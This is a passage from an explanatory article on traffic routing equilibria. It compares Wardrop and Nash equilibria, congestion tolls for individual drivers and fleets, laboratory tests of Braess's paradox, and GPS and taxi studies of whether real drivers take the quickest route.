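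A worst-case ratio describes the worst equilibrium on the worst network, so it is not a forecast for a particular city. In the three-town example, the optimum is also an equilibrium. For the 3,000 cars in the running example, total travel time in pure Nash equilibrium is within two vehicle-minutes of the 70,000 in Wardrop equilibrium.

### Tolls for Wardrop's drivers

Drivers ignore the delay x·c′(x) that their trips cause to others on a link, but a toll worth that much time makes them take it into account. Pigou anticipated the idea, and Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved that such tolls make the system optimum a Wardrop equilibrium on whole networks. If the toll on every link equals x·c′(x) at the optimal flow, a route's travel time plus tolls equals the time that one more driver on it would add to the total. At the optimum, this sum is equal on all used routes between the same origin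 and destination and no lower on unused ones, so no driver gains by switching.

In Pigou's example, the toll on the second road equals the value of half an hour. Half the traffic then takes each road, and the average trip falls to ¾ of an hour. But nobody is better off before the city spends the revenue, because each driver's travel time plus the toll's value in time still adds up to one hour.

In the running example, the optimal flows are 1,167 vehicles on route 1 and 1,833 on route 2. The tolls are worth 11.67 minutes on route 1 and 9.17 minutes on route 2. Since everybody must take one of the two routes, only the difference between the tolls affects traffic, and a toll worth 2.5 minutes on route 1 alone would produce the same flows. This smaller toll raises every driver's travel time plus toll by the equivalent of 50 seconds. The revenue is worth 58 seconds per driver, so returning it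 to them would leave a net gain of 8 seconds per driver.

The same toll works almost perfectly if the traffic consists of 3,000 whole cars. Either 1,166 or 1,167 of them take route 1.

### Tolls that stabilize a bad pattern

On a link with x cars, each car delays the others by a total of (x − 1)·[c(x) − c(x − 1)], rather than x·c′(x), because the driver is one of the x cars. With tolls of this size, switching routes lowers a driver's time plus toll exactly when it lowers the total travel time of all drivers. The optimum is therefore always an equilibrium, but so is every other pattern in which no driver can reduce total travel time by switching alone. Some of these patterns would be unstable without the toll.

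For example, suppose the two links between V and W in the three-town network take 1.5x hours instead of x, and the other links are unchanged. If everyone drives direct, the trips take five hours in total, and without tolls this is the only pure equilibrium. If everyone made a detour, the trips would take 11 hours in total. This is not an equilibrium, because the driver from U to V would switch from the 3.5-hour detour to the direct link, which would take three hours.

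With tolls, that driver pays one hour's worth for the detour, for a total cost of 4.5 hours. On the direct link the driver would delay two others by an hour each, so the toll would raise the cost from three hours to five, and the driver stays on the detour. The driver from V to W stays too, because the detour costs three hours including the toll and the direct link would cost 4.5. The two remaining drivers are in the same positions, so the tolls have created an equilibrium that takes more than twice as long as the optimum.

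Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, calculated the worst case under these tolls for games with equal drivers. It is worse than with no toll, whatever power of flow the travel times contain. The table compares their results with the limits for Wardrop equilibrium without tolls. The last column shows results for the best tolls that depend only on a link's own cost function and the number of cars on it.

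| Highest power of flow | Wardrop, no toll | Whole drivers, no toll | Whole drivers, toll equal to delay caused | Whole drivers, best link-by-link toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.55 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 55.45 |

In Wardrop's model, tolls equal to the delay each driver causes would bring every figure down to one. The results are consistent with the convergence of Nash equilibria to Wardrop's. Paccagnan and Gairing explain that convergence requires each driver's effect on congestion to shrink to zero, but in the worst cases it stays large as the number of drivers grows. Paccagnan and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that these tolls become optimal on a fixed network as the number of drivers grows. If two half-size drivers replace each driver in the three-town example, the toll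 no longer keeps drivers on the detours.

When travel times rise linearly with traffic, tolls designed with knowledge of the whole network can reduce the worst-case ratio of total travel time to the optimum to 2. Paccagnan and Gairing proved that no efficient method can guarantee a lower ratio, even one that assigns every driver a route, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee is much better when each car has little effect on travel times. If the delay a car causes itself is at most a fraction q of its travel time on an otherwise empty link, the best tolls guarantee a ratio of 1 + q. In the running example, q is about 0.001, so the total would be within 0.1% of the optimum.

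A city with ordinary traffic can therefore use Wardrop's formula to set tolls. The warning matters for a few large vehicles or convoys, or for streets that only a few cars use.

### Why a fleet should pay less per vehicle

A fleet already counts the delay f·c′(x) that one of its vehicles causes to the rest of its own vehicles. Charging it the full x·c′(x) would make it count that part twice. The right toll per vehicle is the delay to everyone else,

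(x − f)·c′(x),

as Cominetti and colleagues show in their paper on fleets. A lone driver has an f of almost zero and pays the full toll. A company that controls all the traffic pays nothing, because it would choose the system optimum anyway. Each of K equal fleets pays 1 − 1/K of the full toll.

For the two equal fleets in the running example, that is half the full toll. Without a toll, they put 1,222 vehicles on route 1, compared with 1,167 at the optimum. With the half toll, they choose the optimum. With the full toll, they would put only 1,111 vehicles on route 1, about as far below the optimum as 1,222 is above it, and the total would be 69,630 vehicle-minutes, the same as without any toll.

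Different prices for identical vehicles may be hard to defend in public, and the city would have to know each fleet's flow on every link. Cominetti and colleagues therefore also studied charging everybody the same price. For straight-line travel times, charging half of the full toll lowers their guarantee from 3/2 to 4/3, the same as the limit for Wardrop equilibrium without tolls. They also mention later proofs that tolls which lead fleets to an optimal flow always exist and can be computed efficiently.

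The discount matters less when individual drivers share the roads. If one company controls 1,500 vehicles in the running example and individual drivers control the rest, charging the individual drivers an extra 2.5 minutes on route 1 is enough. They keep time plus toll equal on the two routes, so 1,167 vehicles take route 1 whether the company pays the full toll or nothing, and the discount affects only how much the company pays.

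### Total travel time near an equilibrium

Limits on the worst case are a poor guide to how much a forecast changes if a planner uses Wardrop's equilibrium instead of Nash's on the same network. In 2026, Cheng and Jiang addressed this more directly by comparing the total travel time of an exact Wardrop equilibrium with that of flows in which every driver's route takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the quickest one. If travel times are polynomials of degree at most d, the total can differ from the Wardrop total by a fraction of at most about √(dε) in either direction, however large the network is.

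Because of the square root, small departures from equilibrium can have large effects. In one of Cheng and Jiang's examples, ten copies of Pigou's network are joined end to end, so a trip through all of them takes ten hours at equilibrium. If each tenth of the traffic instead takes the fixed one-hour road in a different copy and the variable road in the other nine, every variable road carries 90% of the traffic and takes 0.9 hours. Each trip then takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours, while the quickest route takes nine. Every driver's trip takes about 1% longer than the quickest route, but 9% less time than at equilibrium.

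Their theorem concerns infinitely small drivers, but it also covers pure Nash equilibria. A driver's route in such an equilibrium is slower than the quickest one by at most the delay their own car would add to the quickest route. The Nash flow therefore meets Cheng and Jiang's condition, with ε equal to the largest such delay as a share of the trip time.

In the running example, one car adds at most 0.01 minutes to a trip of 23.33 minutes, so ε is about 0.0004, and by the general bound the Nash and Wardrop totals differ by no more than about 2%. For the ten-minute road under the fourth-power formula, where an extra car adds 0.18 seconds at capacity, the bound is about 3%. The bound is much tighter on series-parallel networks, where the total can rise by at most a fraction ε and fall by at most about hε, where h is the largest number of links in a route. For the two routes in the running example,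 that is 0.04% in either direction, or about 30 vehicle-minutes out of 70,000.

For single cars, a planner can therefore use Wardrop equilibrium in place of a pure Nash equilibrium and still get the total right to within a few per cent, even on an unfavourable network. The bound is much weaker for large fleets. A company with 20% of the traffic on that ten-minute road counts a delay of 1.2 minutes on a trip of 11.5 minutes, so ε can be as high as 10%, and the exact form of the bound then allows a total more than twice Wardrop's. The real difference may be far smaller (the total for the two fleets in the running example is only 0.5% below Wardrop's), but a planner would have to calculate the fleets' equilibrium to find out.

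## What laboratory groups and real drivers do

Wardrop's and Nash's concepts both assume that drivers know the travel times and take the quickest available route. Economists have tested this by paying students to choose between imaginary roads, and transport researchers by tracking real trips. Where they measured the traffic on each road, it was close to the prediction, although many drivers took a slower route than necessary. The time these drivers lose is typically hundreds of times greater than the delay that separates the two concepts for a single car.

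### Two roads and eighteen students

In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues had groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 + 2m units of time with m drivers on it, and the side road took 12 + 3s with s drivers. In each period, a student earned 40 points minus the travel time. In six groups, students saw only the time on the road they had just taken, and in six others they saw the times on both roads.

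When 12 drivers use the main road and 6 use the side road, both trips take 30 units of time, so this split is the Wardrop equilibrium. It is also the only split that is a pure Nash equilibrium. A driver who switched from the main road would need 33 units, and one who switched from the side road would need 32. At any other split, some driver would gain by switching. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between the two concepts, even though one car adds two or three units to a 30-unit trip, far more than it would on a real road.

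The average number of drivers on the side road was 5.98 in the groups with less information and 6.06 in the others. Every group's average was within 0.17 of six. But the number on the side road fluctuated widely until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9, and between four and five of the 18 students changed roads in an average period. Each excess driver on either road adds five units to the difference between the two travel times, so differences of five or ten units were common.

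Selten and colleagues rejected a mixed equilibrium as an explanation for the students' constant switching. In that equilibrium, all 18 students would follow the same random rule, each taking the main road with probability 0.68, and the side road would carry 5.72 drivers on average. Every group's average was higher than that, and the rule implies 72% more switching than the students did.

Mixed equilibria in which players behave differently are harder to rule out. Suppose eight students always take the main road and the other ten take it with probability 0.4. This is also a Nash equilibrium, with an average of exactly six drivers on the side road, a standard deviation of 1.55 and 4.8 changes of road per period. The observed traffic counts are similar, but the individual records don't fit this equilibrium because only four of the 216 students never changed roads.

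Students who switched roads more often tended to earn less. About 44% mostly switched after a bad result, and 14% mostly switched after a good one, perhaps because they expected others to crowd onto the road that had just been quick. The rest followed neither pattern clearly.

Selten and colleagues also simulated players who did not work out an equilibrium. Each had four strategies: take the main road, take the side road, switch after a bad result, or switch after a good one. Players were more likely to use a strategy the more it had earned so far. In these simulations, an average of 5.88 players took the side road, with a standard deviation of 1.65. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, since the researchers tried 12,100 sets of starting weights and only one reproduced all six features of the data they compared. Still, the simulations show that a group can get close to the equilibrium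 split by trial and error.

### Braess's paradox in the laboratory

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) tested whether an extra road makes people worse off in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*. The first of that study's two experiments, as described by Gisches and Rapoport (2012) in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, used Braess's network and groups of 18 students. The travel time on each narrow link was ten units multiplied by the number of drivers using it, and each wide link always took 210 units. Without the connecting link, the equilibrium has nine drivers on each route, and every trip takes 300 units. With the link, the equilibrium has all 18 drivers on the zig-zag route, and every trip takes 360 units.

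The two concepts agree here as well. A narrow link takes at most 180 units, even with everyone on it, so the zig-zag is quicker than an outer route whatever the other drivers do. In the earlier version of the network, a wide link took as long as a full narrow one, which allowed Nash equilibria with one driver on each outer route. The slower wide links remove those equilibria.

The students played 40 rounds on each network. They moved gradually to the zig-zag, despite a sharp fall in their earnings, and it made no difference which network they played first. Traffic varied from round to round, and this variation shrank very slowly. The slow progress is a little surprising, because the zig-zag is always the quickest choice and a student didn't have to guess what the others would do.

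Gisches and Rapoport then made the task harder. Ten groups of 18 played 60 rounds on a network with six routes, two of which used free connecting links. They then played 60 rounds without those links, which left four routes. In the pure equilibrium with the links, six drivers take one of the two routes that use them, 12 take the other and none take the remaining four. This is also Wardrop's prediction, because travel times on the two used routes are equal. Half of the groups saw everybody's choices after each round, while the others saw only how many people had taken their own route. The table shows averages for the last ten rounds on each network.

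| | Wardrop and pure Nash | Symmetric mixed Nash | Groups that saw everything | Groups that saw their own route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip without the links | 190 | 203 | 199 | 195 |
| Average trip with the links | 240 | 253 | 236 | 235 |
| Drivers on old routes with the links | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The links made the average trip about 20% longer, so the paradox appeared in this larger network too. Without the links, the average trip took longer than in the pure equilibrium but less time than in the mixed one. The split of drivers among the routes was closer to the pure equilibrium. The two routes most sensitive to congestion together carried 6.2 drivers in the groups with full information and 6.1 in the others, compared with 6 in the pure equilibrium and 5.7 in the mixed one.

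With the links, trips were slightly shorter than in either equilibrium because a few students stayed on the old routes, which reduced congestion on the new ones. Gisches and Rapoport suggest that these students may have hoped others would copy them, which would have left everyone better off. In the groups with full information, on average about 8.6 of the 18 students took an old route in the first round and 2.4 in the last.

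Students varied widely in how often they switched routes. In one typical group, a student took the same route in all 60 rounds on each network, while four others switched in almost every round.

Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009), in *Network architecture and traffic flows*, tested Braess's paradox and the related Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, in which improving a road saves nobody any time. Suppose the city in the example at the start of this article doubles the capacity of the narrow road, so that it takes 10 + x/200 minutes instead of 10 + x/100. The 1,000 drivers already on it would at first need only 15 minutes. Others would then leave the 20-minute wide road to join them, until all 2,000 cars were on the narrow road and the trip took 20 minutes again.

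In the experiment by Morgan and colleagues, players' adjustments undermined the short-term gains from such improvements and worsened the losses in Braess's network. Total flows were close to equilibrium, but there were systematic deviations that a simple model of learning from past rewards could broadly explain. Gisches and Rapoport describe this experiment's support for Braess's paradox as statistically significant but weaker than in the first experiment by Rapoport and colleagues. Both teams compared behavior with the equilibrium of a single round, although a group that plays many rounds could in principle learn to cooperate.

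### More players and bigger players

To test whether Nash equilibria approach Wardrop's as the group grows, an experimenter would have to keep the total traffic constant and make each player a smaller part of it. In a 2006 experiment that Gisches and Rapoport summarize, Rapoport and others used groups of 10, 20 and 40, and found strong support for Braess's paradox. But they kept the link cost functions the same, so a larger group also meant more traffic.

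In all these experiments, each participant chose a route for one vehicle. Players who each control several vehicles would provide a much sharper test. Suppose that in the 18-car version of Braess's network, with the connecting link open, two people each control nine cars and want to minimize the total travel time of their own cars. At the Nash equilibrium, each sends five cars by the zig-zag route and two by each outer route. Each narrow link then carries 14 cars, seven from each player, and takes 140 units. The link's marginal travel time for each player is therefore 140 + 7 × 10 = 210, the same as the wide link's.

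The average trip would take 311 units, 49 fewer than the 360 at the Wardrop equilibrium. With the links open, the groups in the larger network missed the pure prediction by only four or five units. If the two players put all their cars on the zig-zag instead, that would be evidence that people ignore the delay they cause themselves even when it is large.

### How many drivers take the quickest route

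Field researchers can't set the link cost functions, but they can check whether a driver could have taken a quicker route. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, analyzed 25,157 trips by 143 drivers in Minneapolis and St Paul in 2008. GPS receivers in the cars recorded their positions for up to 13 weeks. The researchers used these records to estimate the average speed on each road at different times of day and then calculated the quickest route for each trip.

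Only 34% of trips followed the quickest route exactly. For commutes, which are usually longer and offer more alternatives, the figure was 13.5%. Counting routes that differed from the quickest one by up to 10% raised these figures to about 40% and 22%. Zhu and Levinson also review earlier studies, which found that 37% of people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and 43% in Turin followed the quickest route.

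These percentages overstate drivers' mistakes, because even a perfect Wardrop equilibrium could fail this test. In the running example with 3,000 vehicles, both routes take 23⅓ minutes. A researcher with slightly imperfect data would conclude that one was quicker, and either 44% or 56% of the drivers would then seem to be on the wrong route, although none of them could save any time by switching.

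The time drivers lose is a fairer measure. For about half of the trips in Minneapolis and St Paul, the chosen route was less than 30 seconds slower than the quickest one, and for almost 90% it was less than five minutes slower. But five minutes is a large part of the average commute there, which takes 24 minutes. About 30% of commutes took at least 20% longer than they had to.

Some of this loss may not be real. The route with the shortest estimated time is likely to be one whose time was underestimated. A detour to drop off a child also counts as lost time unless the car stops for more than five minutes. The study began a few weeks before a major bridge reopened and followed drivers whom the reopening was likely to affect, so some of them may still have been looking for their best route.

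Drivers may also accept a slower trip for other reasons. Tang, Levinson and Cheng relate the use of slower routes partly to trip length, the number of turns and the driver's age, and suggest that people care about more than average travel time. Wardrop acknowledged this in 1952. A model can count such preferences along with travel time and still use either equilibrium concept. But if it assumes enough hidden preferences, almost any choice can be the best one for the driver, and the theory becomes hard to test.

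### Students travelling to school in Singapore

In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) studied 15,875 Singapore students who carried sensors for up to four days. They compared each student with similar students rather than with a calculated quickest route. Similar students lived within about 400 metres of each other, left home in the same 20-minute period, went to the same school and used the same mode of transport, either car or public transport.

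Among students who were not the fastest in their group, the median student took 4 minutes and 40 seconds longer than the fastest one. The mean difference was about six minutes, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. About 5% of students took over 22 minutes longer. About 94% of those who kept to the same means of transport also took the same route every day.

The fastest student in a group is sometimes just the one who had the best luck with traffic lights or buses that morning. Monnot and colleagues found that the same student was fastest every day in 113 of the 230 groups that had the same members on at least two days. They regard this as a sign of consistency. But their groups contained only about two and a half trips on average, and with two students and two days, the same student would be fastest both times in half of all cases by chance. Much of the measured loss could therefore come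 from daily luck rather than a bad choice of route. The figures also cover buses and trains, so they are only indirect evidence about drivers.

An earlier paper from the same project, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), reached a more favourable conclusion. It described the typical student's behaviour as "nearly optimal" and estimated that total travel time was between 11% and 22% above the system optimum.

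### Wrong routes but nearly right traffic

Forecasters usually care more about the traffic on each road than about individual trips. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, examined both using about 190,000 taxi trips on one weekday in Shenzhen, China. They estimated travel times from the taxis' movements. For each trip, they calculated the quickest route in actual traffic (as at a Wardrop equilibrium), the quickest route on empty roads, and the route that would add the least to everyone's total travel time (as at the system optimum).

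Only 28% of the taxi trips exactly followed the quickest route in actual traffic, and 38% did if the route could differ by up to 10%. The routes that would have been quickest on empty roads matched just as many trips, so there was no sign in the individual trips that drivers took congestion into account.

The results were quite different for the total number of taxis passing through each junction. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman compared the actual totals with those that each set of calculated routes would have produced. The quickest routes in actual traffic explained 89% of the variation between junctions, with an average error of 19 taxis per junction. The empty-road routes explained 75%, with an average error of 27, and the system optimum explained 60%, with an average error of 41.

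The totals can fit better than the individual trips because drivers' deviations partly cancel out. If one driver takes a northern road instead of a southern one and another does the reverse, both trips fail the test but the counts are still right. Errors in the empty-road routes cancel out less because these routes put too much traffic on the big east–west roads, where congestion makes the real trip slower.

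The 89% is less impressive than it sounds, because real and calculated routes start and end at the same places, so any sensible rule would get many of the junction counts roughly right. The improvement from 75% to 89% is a better measure of what Wardrop's assumption adds. Taxi drivers may also know the city better than most people. The calculation used the congestion that the real traffic had produced, so it tested whether the observed traffic was close to an equilibrium, not whether a planner could have predicted that traffic from link cost functions.

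### Habits and the size of one car

On the ten-minute road discussed earlier, the delay that a Nash driver counts and a Wardrop driver ignores is 0.18 seconds when traffic is at capacity. A Minneapolis driver whose route is 30 seconds slower than the quickest one loses about 170 times as much. The median loss in Singapore is more than 1,500 times as large. Even if nine tenths of that loss were due to luck, the rest would be about 150 times as large as the 0.18-second delay.

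A field study of ordinary drivers is therefore unlikely to show which of the two concepts is right. The errors are evidence against an assumption that both concepts share, and replacing Wardrop's test with Nash's would correct almost none of them. Under the worst-case bound in the previous section, errors of 10% could more than double total travel time, but the junction counts in Shenzhen suggest that the effect on real traffic is much smaller, at least on the number of vehicles on each road.

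For fleets, the difference between Wardrop and Nash equilibrium can be as large as the effect of drivers' errors. But fleets shift traffic in a predictable direction, while some of the commuters' errors cancel out. In the running example, two equal fleets leave one route 100 seconds slower than the other. An engineer could not tell from travel times alone whether fleets caused such a gap or many commuters preferred the slower road. The engineer would also need to know which vehicles belonged to the fleets.

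### Does equilibrium describe the long-run average?

A defender of equilibrium can reply that it is meant to describe average traffic over a long period, not traffic on a particular day. The two-road experiment supports this reply for the number of drivers. The number on the side road kept fluctuating for 200 periods, but its average was almost exactly six. The Dublin counts described earlier also varied from week to week.

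Average travel times fit less well. With the fluctuations that Selten and colleagues observed, the average trip took about 30.8 units instead of 30. Extra drivers slow a road when it has the most people on it, so busy days add more total travel time than quiet days save. The error is under 3%, but more days of data would not remove it.

Averaging also fails on routes that should be empty. Errors can cancel out on a road that should carry six drivers, since it can carry five one day and seven the next, but on a road that should carry none, every error adds traffic. In the experiment by Gisches and Rapoport, between two and three of the 18 students were still on routes with a predicted flow of zero during the last ten rounds. More practice might have reduced this number further, but the average would have stayed above zero as long as students made random errors.

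The reply also does little to explain the slow routes in Minneapolis and St Paul. Zhu and Levinson calculated the quickest routes from speeds averaged over several weeks, so one day's bad traffic cannot account for most of the lost time. If long-run averages were all that mattered, drivers who make the same trip every week should have found the quickest routes.

In Shenzhen the agreement came from averaging over many drivers on a single day, rather than over many days. Individual errors cancel in such an average only if there is enough traffic and the errors aren't all in the same direction. If most commuters avoid a new tunnel because they dislike tunnels, a forecast based only on travel time will be wrong every day, whichever equilibrium the planner uses.
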